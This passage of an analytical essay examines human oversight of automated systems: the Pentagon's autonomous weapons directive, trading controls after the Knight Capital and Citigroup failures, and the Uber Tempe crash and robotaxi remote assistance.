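It is reasonable to argue for exempting these weapons from senior review because they defend a small area, are meant to attack objects, and have been used by navies and armies for decades. But a weapon meant to attack objects can still kill people by mistake. The crew that killed two airmen in the Tornado believed they were firing at a missile. Patriot's automatic operation was also far better suited to a heavy missile raid than to the sky full of friendly aircraft in which the Army used it in 2003. Moving a reviewed weapon to a very different environment could trigger a new review, but this safeguard doesn't cover exempt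 weapons because they have no earlier approval to reconsider.

Exempt weapons must still undergo realistic testing and legal review, and their operators need training. The armed services must also watch for changes in the environment that call for further tests. But exempt weapons do not need approval from officials outside the programme, who might be more willing to reject it.

Few weapons seem to have faced that decision. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the review, and in January 2023 an official declined to tell the organisation whether any had since. There is therefore little public evidence of how strict the review would be in practice. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in "cases of urgent military need".

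### Judgment before launch

The Pentagon deliberately left the word "appropriate" vague. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement at the United Nations that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. An operator defending a ship in the open sea may reasonably leave more to the machine than one attacking vehicles near a town.

Defenders of the wording also argue that a person can exercise judgment before launch. Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile. Nobody supervises its final approach, but the pilot who launched it has decided whom to attack. Wood makes a similar argument about weapons that nobody can call back. A rule requiring a person to watch or approve every later step would exclude weapons that militaries have used for decades without much controversy.

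This defence is sound as long as the situation at the moment of attack resembles the one the person judged. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The brigade chose a "specific target group", so the weapon seemed semi-autonomous at launch. But if the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the targets a person selected.

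The difficulty grows quickly with delay. A vehicle travelling at speed v for time τ could be anywhere in an area of up to

π × (v × τ)².

If a tank moves at 30 kilometres an hour, it could be up to 1 kilometre away after 2 minutes, so the drones would have to search about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it could be 10 kilometres away, and the drones would have to search about 314 square kilometres, where they may come across many vehicles that nobody considered before launch.

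The value of a judgment made before launch therefore depends on how tightly the weapon is limited in time and place. Human Rights Watch welcomed the 2023 addition of geographic limits to the directive's design requirements, which had previously mentioned only time. But the directive sets no maximum for either. It requires a weapon to stay within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so a commander who intended a search of 314 square kilometres could comply as easily as one who intended a search of 3. The law of war and the rules of engagement would still apply to both.

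Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment or make clear who decides what level is appropriate. The second objection is only partly fair, because the directive names the senior officials who must assess this for weapons that need their approval. For exempt weapons, the decision is made through the ordinary process for developing and buying arms.

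The organisation also criticises the department for deleting several references to "control". It prefers that word because control includes the physical ability to prevent harm as well as the mental act of judging. An official answered that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment, and that removing it was more accurate. The distinction matters for on-the-loop supervision because an operator may correctly judge that a weapon is making a mistake but be unable to stop it in time. The directive still requires supervised weapons to let their operators intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

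A new definition of "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Human Rights Watch does not quote that part, and its fear that the definition covers only attacks on the wrong target, leaving out unintended harm to civilians nearby, is a weaker objection.

The most serious problem is that outsiders can't tell whether a weapon meets the standard. The department could require commanders to record how long and over what area a weapon may search, and what it does if communications fail. Reviewers could then compare those limits with the weapon's tests and later use. Context does matter, as the department argues, but reviewers could make this comparison even if the right limits differed between missions.

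Human Rights Watch wants to go further, with national laws and a treaty prohibiting weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control". Countries have discussed such limits at the United Nations for years without agreeing on any. "Meaningful" would need as much explanation as "appropriate", but a ban on targeting people would give commanders a clearer boundary.

### A new version, due in September 2026

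On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of military AI but also for reliable, controllable systems. CSIS notes that the order would put the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time.

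The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This nearly defines human-on-the-loop supervision, but it doesn't say when the correction must happen. An officer who studied a mistaken strike the next day and had the software corrected might satisfy it. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon is stricter because it requires that the operator be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. If the revision replaced this definition with the memorandum's, the Pentagon could describe a weapon as controllable even if nobody could stop its attacks.

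Trump also wants to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had clashed with Anthropic, an AI company, over issues including the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum would take away the supplier's power to stop a system and leave that power with the military.

Just Security recommends that the revision clarify how closely a "specific target group" must be defined, which would help in cases like the scattered tanks. CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. When such software orders a drone to attack, no person has selected the target, even though the drone may look semi-autonomous because it attacks only what it is told to attack.

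The CSIS proposal would close a gap, but it would not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn warned at a congressional hearing that people often lack the time or information to challenge such recommendations, and said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

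Some members of Congress would rather put the rules into law. NOTUS reported before the deadline that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", again without defining them. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The reporting requirement might achieve more than the repeated phrase, because Congress would learn when supervision had failed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully protect the human role in decisions to use force.

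The deadline passed with no public sign of a new directive. Military Times still cited the 2023 version on 16 September, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon has also been planning a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring its scattered drone programmes together. The command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

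## Electronic trading: limits enforced by machine

The Pentagon lets commanders decide how tightly to limit a weapon, but American stockbrokers have less freedom with their trading software. Since 2011, the federal Market Access Rule has required brokers to set financial limits in advance and reject any order that would exceed them. A broker's software can make more than a thousand trades a second, too many for a person to approve individually. A person can watch the totals and halt the system, but this prevents losses only if the halt takes effect in time.

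### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it traded 397 million shares by mistake in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

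The fault was in SMARS, Knight's automated order router. SMARS received a customer's "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, had used a counter of shares traded to stop once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop.

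In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, the yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. On that server, the flag would still start Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

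From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Before the opening, Knight also received 212 parent orders that would start Power Peg. Once trading began, the faulty code kept sending child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

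Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not tell from its growth which system was at fault. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and did not display the account limits, which the person watching had to remember. It also fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures.

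Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was reasonable to suspect new code on its first day, but without it the flag started Power Peg on those servers too, and the errors multiplied. Disconnecting SMARS would have been safer because it did not require anyone to understand the fault. It would also have interrupted legitimate business, which is a reason to decide in advance who may do it and when.

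### What a 30-second reaction costs

Knight's two unwanted positions add up to $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, the average rate of growth was

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second.

A person who needed 30 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and stop the system would therefore have let a position of about $74 million build up. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The table compares these cases with a hypothetical limit of $200 million for the whole firm. Its figures are based on the assumption that the position grew steadily and that losses were proportional to its size.

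| What stops the orders | Time to stop | Unwanted position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| Person who reacts in 30 seconds | 30 seconds | $74 million | $5 million |
| Automatic limit of $200 million | 81 seconds | $200 million | $14 million |
| Knight's staff on the day | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real rate probably rose after the failed fix, so the position may have grown more slowly at first. Even so, an automatic limit a hundred times as high as the one on the 33 Account would have prevented about 97 per cent of the loss. An alert person who reacted within 30 seconds could have stopped the trading before it reached that limit, but Knight's staff were much slower, and the limit would have worked whether or not they understood the fault.

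A limit also has to include orders that have not yet traded. If an account holds $1.9 million and has orders for another $1 million at the exchanges, blocking new orders once it holds $2 million could still leave it with $2.9 million. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not include outstanding orders.

A different check would not have needed a dollar threshold at all. For each parent order, a router can require that

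shares traded + shares in outstanding child orders ≤ shares in the parent order.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control would have stopped Power Peg as soon as it tried to exceed the first customer's order.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. As codified in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the rule requires two kinds of financial control. A broker must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole. It must also reject erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed suitable price or size limits or appear to be duplicates.

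The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them. The broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the ultimate client better, but it cannot hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system.

The SEC found that Knight had violated several parts of the rule:

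| Provision | What Knight failed to do |
|---|---|
| (c)(1)(i), capital thresholds | Connect a firm-wide limit to a control that would block further orders |
| (c)(1)(ii), erroneous orders | Check orders immediately before SMARS sent them to the market |
| (b), overall system of controls | Keep an adequate written description of its controls, manage new and unused code safely, and guide staff through an incident |
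| (e)(1), regular review | Properly assess whether its controls were effective |
| (e)(2), annual certification | Have its chief executive certify that the controls complied with the rule |

The first two failures explain how the loss became so large. Knight limited the price of some orders to within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but this limit did not apply to the 212 parent orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, so it was familiar with self-enforcing limits.

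Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar gaps elsewhere, which people have to do even when software enforces the limits.

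Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Price bands and trading halts

Exchanges also enforce their own limits. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, they began to pause trading in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), price bands later replaced these pauses. The SEC approved the bands as a pilot two months before Knight's failure and made them permanent in 2019.

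The LULD Plan, named after its "limit up/limit down" mechanism, sets the bands at

reference price × (1 ± p),

where the reference price is the average over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, p is 5 per cent for larger companies' shares above $3 and 10 per cent for most others. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which it can extend by another five.

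Fifteen seconds gives other firms' software plenty of time to respond but gives a person very little. Five minutes is long enough for someone to find and cancel a faulty order, and for investors to decide whether to buy, sell or wait, as Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* suggests. The pause doesn't identify the firm that made the mistake, so that firm has to realise that it should be checking for a faulty order.

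A slow fall may not trigger a pause, because the reference price, an average over the past five minutes, falls too. If a stock drops steadily by 1 per cent a minute, that average is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, so the current price is about 2.5 per cent below it. The stock could lose 18 per cent in 20 minutes without reaching a 5 per cent band.

A market-wide halt stops trading in all stocks after a severe fall in the overall market, giving everyone time to respond at once. According to CertFuel, a study website for securities exams, only a fall of 20 per cent triggers a halt after 3:25 p.m., but smaller falls can trigger one earlier in the day.

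These limits protect the market better than they protect the firm making the mistake. In 75 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to a price move of over 5 per cent. Price bands might have paused trading in some of those 75, but Knight could probably have kept building its position in many of the other stocks. Only Knight's own systems could add up its exposure across all 154.

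### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the resulting basket of 349 orders was worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, traces the basket through Citigroup's systems.

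| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked before the trader could send them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Left free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the orders about 14 minutes later. That was still 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

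Citigroup's order system had "hard" blocks, which traders could not override, and "soft" blocks, which they could. The basket produced 711 warnings of both kinds in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling through the list. A second pop-up then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

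This was rubber-stamping, but the warnings made it easy. In a smaller incident in November 2020, another trader had closed a pop-up in the same system, explaining that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, also cites a 2020 internal audit that found nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

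The people monitoring the algorithm did no better. The usual team was on leave, and its replacements normally handled outside clients' orders. Within six seconds, they received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Instead of escalating the alerts, they called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team had a system that filtered out nearly all the alerts. It emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

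The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, on a screen showing the desk's overall exposure, and after several attempts cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. At the morning's average rate, Citigroup sold about another $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes. The two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

### When limits fail

The Citigroup trader did check the size of the basket before sending it. But a data feed had failed, and the field the trader looked at had replaced the missing index price with −1, so it displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. A soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million was triggered, but because of the same missing data, its warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. A system that can't calculate a quantity it is supposed to limit should normally refuse the order. Refusal is fairly safe in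 trading, since it usually does no more harm than delaying a sale.

A machine can easily check an order against a size limit because money and shares can be counted. The limit works the same way whether the order comes from a person, a simple router or an AI model, and enforcing it doesn't require understanding the model's reasons. But it treats a foolish trade the same as a sensible one of the same size. Software sandboxes for AI agents have a similar weakness when an agent does harm using the access it has.

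A limit can also be too high to matter. Merrill Lynch, another American broker, had a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). One order could have equalled about 63 days of trading. Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one of them, shares in the oil company Anadarko fell from more than $90 to 1 cent in less than a second (Fortune, 2016).

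A limit that is too low blocks legitimate trades, which gives people a reason to raise it or switch it off. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a stock when the stock's price moved by a set percentage after an order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices more volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 incident, in which the control suspended only 8 orders. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Most of the changes were not increases, but a limit that traders can change on their own offers little protection from their mistakes.

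Goldman Sachs had an automatic block that shut off outgoing options orders when their rate became too high. In August 2013, during a flood of mispriced orders, an employee lifted it several times. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. The SEC found that staff responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the firm's policy on them.

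Limits that look safe separately can also add up to a dangerous total. Citigroup's hard block on the value of each order was $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could in principle reach

349 × $2 billion = $698 billion

without triggering it. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, but 349 orders could still total $87 billion. The basket needed a limit of its own. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA found that it would have prevented the incident. The London desk adopted the same $4 billion limit 11 days afterwards.

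Even that limit could let large errors through. If a trader meant to sell $58 million and entered $3.9 billion, the basket could pass, although it would be almost three times what Citigroup sold by mistake in 2022. A much lower limit would interfere with legitimate trades, since the client's trade that morning was worth more than $1 billion. Citigroup could instead require a second person to approve baskets between, say, $100 million and $4 billion. Such requests might be rare enough for the second person to examine each one, provided that person could see what the trader had intended.

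Limits sometimes cause harm. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which would have moved them between accounts without affecting the market. The exchange rejected both orders, as intended, because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders, and its staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and entered an order for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the order pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

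The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, which could not reveal gaps between them. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. That May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange discovered the problem. Citigroup's risk monitors had received no warning, because the disabled check would have sent it.

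## Automated driving: from the watching driver to the remote fleet

When a broker's software rejects a doubtful order, the result is usually just a delay, but a moving car has no equally safe fallback, since stopping suddenly can cause a crash. Companies that develop automated cars have therefore kept people on hand for situations the software can't manage, though increasingly far from the controls. In test cars, a safety driver watches the road throughout. Some cars on sale let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over. Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, and staff in an office answer questions the software sends them.

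### The safety driver in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

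| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and response | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
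| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Driver's steering switches the software off | Starts to steer |

The software failed to predict Herzberg's path because it discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated her as standing still or predicted she would travel along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

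The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The driver got no alert during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, but would not brake hard to soften the impact. Parasuraman and Riley had warned that false alarms lead people to ignore real ones, and Uber avoided that problem by delaying the alert until it was almost useless.

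The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

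Would an attentive driver have had enough time? The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from her. It was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, and could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance was

19.7² / (2 × 9) ≈ 22 metres.

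That left 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to notice her, understand the danger and brake. The NTSB allowed only 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve, which seems to include a margin. On either figure, an attentive driver could probably have saved her, but looking up a second before impact was too late.

The driver had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Unlike the participants in the laboratory studies, she chose her distraction, and Uber's rules forbade it. But she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had plenty of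 experience to suggest that looking away was harmless.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make recording easier. This change let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would also have discouraged the driver from watching television.

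Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it used them to identify 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, nine of whom it dismissed. Because it reviewed so few recordings, the true number may have been much higher. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for automating a task with so little regard for the people left in charge.

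When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. The same brakes would stop the car in about 7 metres at the lower speed instead of 22, so the driver would have more time to react even without paying closer attention.

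### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

The driver faced criminal charges, but the company did not. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, prosecutors had not decided whether to charge the driver, according to Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

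In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in a summary of Elish's work that this can happen by accident or by intention. In an Observer column, John Naughton applied the idea to the Uber driver, comparing her position with those of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed in 2009.

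The comparison is only partly convincing. The driver could brake or steer at any moment, and for at least a couple of seconds, doing either might have saved Herzberg. Uber had trained her to expect people crossing in the wrong place and to keep her hands near the wheel. She knew that her main job was to watch the road. There is also a practical case for holding safety drivers responsible, because if they could ignore the road without consequence, the public would lose some of the protection the drivers are there to provide.

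But she had no say in the decisions to disable the Volvo's brakes, withhold the alert or remove her colleague. Uber can be blamed for making safety depend on her watching the road, even if she is also blamed for not watching it. The case fits Elish's account in that only she faced criminal punishment, although the company could have done more to prevent another death. A watchful driver who had relied on the software's alert would have been a clearer example of a moral crumple zone, because nobody can stop a car in 0.2 seconds.

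### Taking over on request

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road. The NTSB found that drivers' inattention and overreliance on level 2 systems contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. At level 3, known as *conditional automation*, the driver can stop watching but must take over when the car requests it.

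Level 3 relieves drivers of monitoring, which people do badly, provided the car detects early enough that it is reaching its limits. The car's takeover request means the driver doesn't have to notice the problem, but the driver still has to look up, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Average takeover times ranged from about 0.7 seconds to nearly 20, with an overall average of 2.7. People reacted more slowly if they had been holding a phone or tablet, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover earlier in the same experiment.

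A car has to allow for drivers who take much longer than the average of 2.7 seconds to resume control. In an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. Some of the slower participants would presumably have hurried in an emergency, so the upper figure is a better guide to planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, than to sudden hazards.

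Drivers who take over quickly may still do it badly. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers warned 5 seconds before reaching an obstacle reacted sooner than those warned 7 seconds before, but generally responded less well. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers who had been looking away needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. One reason may be the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found in people who only watched.

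Real takeovers could be worse than simulated ones, because participants in a simulator expect something to happen. After months of trouble-free commuting, a driver may no longer expect to take over, and may have moved the seat back or fallen asleep.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in that time. The car must also brake for sudden dangers without waiting for the driver. A level 3 car that meets these conditions can keep its occupants reasonably safe even if nobody responds. The driver is therefore needed mainly to let the journey continue, as remote staff are for a robotaxi.

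### Where a driverless car may go

The *operational design domain*, or envelope, of an automated car is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to drive, including roads, area, speed and weather. A level 4 car can complete trips without a driver, but only within these conditions.

Uber's test cars in Tempe also had an operational design domain. It covered certain mapped routes at speeds up to 45 mph and excluded motorways, heavy rain and snow. The software refused to start anywhere else, but the driver had to notice bad weather and stop using the system. The limits didn't exclude roads where people crossed away from crosswalks, a situation the software couldn't handle. Uber tested on such roads by day and by night, and safety drivers told the NTSB that they often met people crossing this way.

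A car also needs a way to stop safely when it reaches a limit or develops a fault. Engineers call this safe stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. Pulling onto a hard shoulder is usually better than stopping in a lane, but the car has to find a shoulder first. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, describes a lorry that pulls off the motorway by itself if remote staff don't answer. Waymo's robotaxis can keep driving after losing their connection until they find somewhere to pull over.

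Local authorities sometimes want a narrower operating domain than the company does. Between the start of the school year and late 2025, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas at least 19 times, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. It had updated its software in November and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Suspending service would have meant fewer trips, but it would have prevented violations in those districts even if the update failed. The cars continued to pass stopped buses after the software recall.

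### Advice from a distance

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how people remotely assist their vehicles. The table combines their letters with later answers published in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays are for one-way signals.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve actions outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140; 500 at worst |
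| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | Answer limited kinds of question | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, reposition the car and, as a last resort, drive it | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise or suggest a path | 333 at worst |

Waymo also has a tool that lets specialist staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training. Tesla's cars allow staff to take control only at speeds of 2 mph or less, and then limit them to 10 mph.

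Waymo's remote staff answer requests from cars, usually within seconds, then return to a pool to await the next one. They do not watch for mistakes, so they are not on the loop in the way the Tempe driver was supposed to be. If a car misjudges a cyclist without recognising its uncertainty, it sends no request, and nobody is in a position to stop it. NTSB investigators describe a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a pupil, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, but avoiding the collision had been left entirely to the software.

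A remote person is in the loop for a manoeuvre when the car stops and waits for their answer. At Motional, for example, a car facing unusual traffic controls can stop and propose a plan for an agent to approve. The software can still prevent the approved manoeuvre if something is in the way.

Markey's staff were particularly concerned about delays and about Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla's staff can drive cars remotely at that speed, so its delay matters, but the company gave no figure. When staff are only advising a stationary car, whether the advice is right matters more than the delay, and a quarter of a second matters much less than the several seconds a person needs to look at the scene, or the wait if everyone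 is busy.

In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB reports that the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. The agent was in Michigan, so distance from the Philippines does not explain the error. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, at least one of them before the agent replied, which may have made the wrong answer seem more plausible.

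All seven companies say their software can reject unsafe advice. Markey's staff argue that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The claim may be true of only some advice. If an agent suggests a path through a parked lorry, the sensors can detect the lorry and the software can reject the path. But the Austin car's software sent its question because it could not determine whether the signals were active, so it could not reliably check the agent's answer. Staying put until the stop arms folded would have been safer, though a car that always waited for certainty might block the road.

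### How many cars can one person help?

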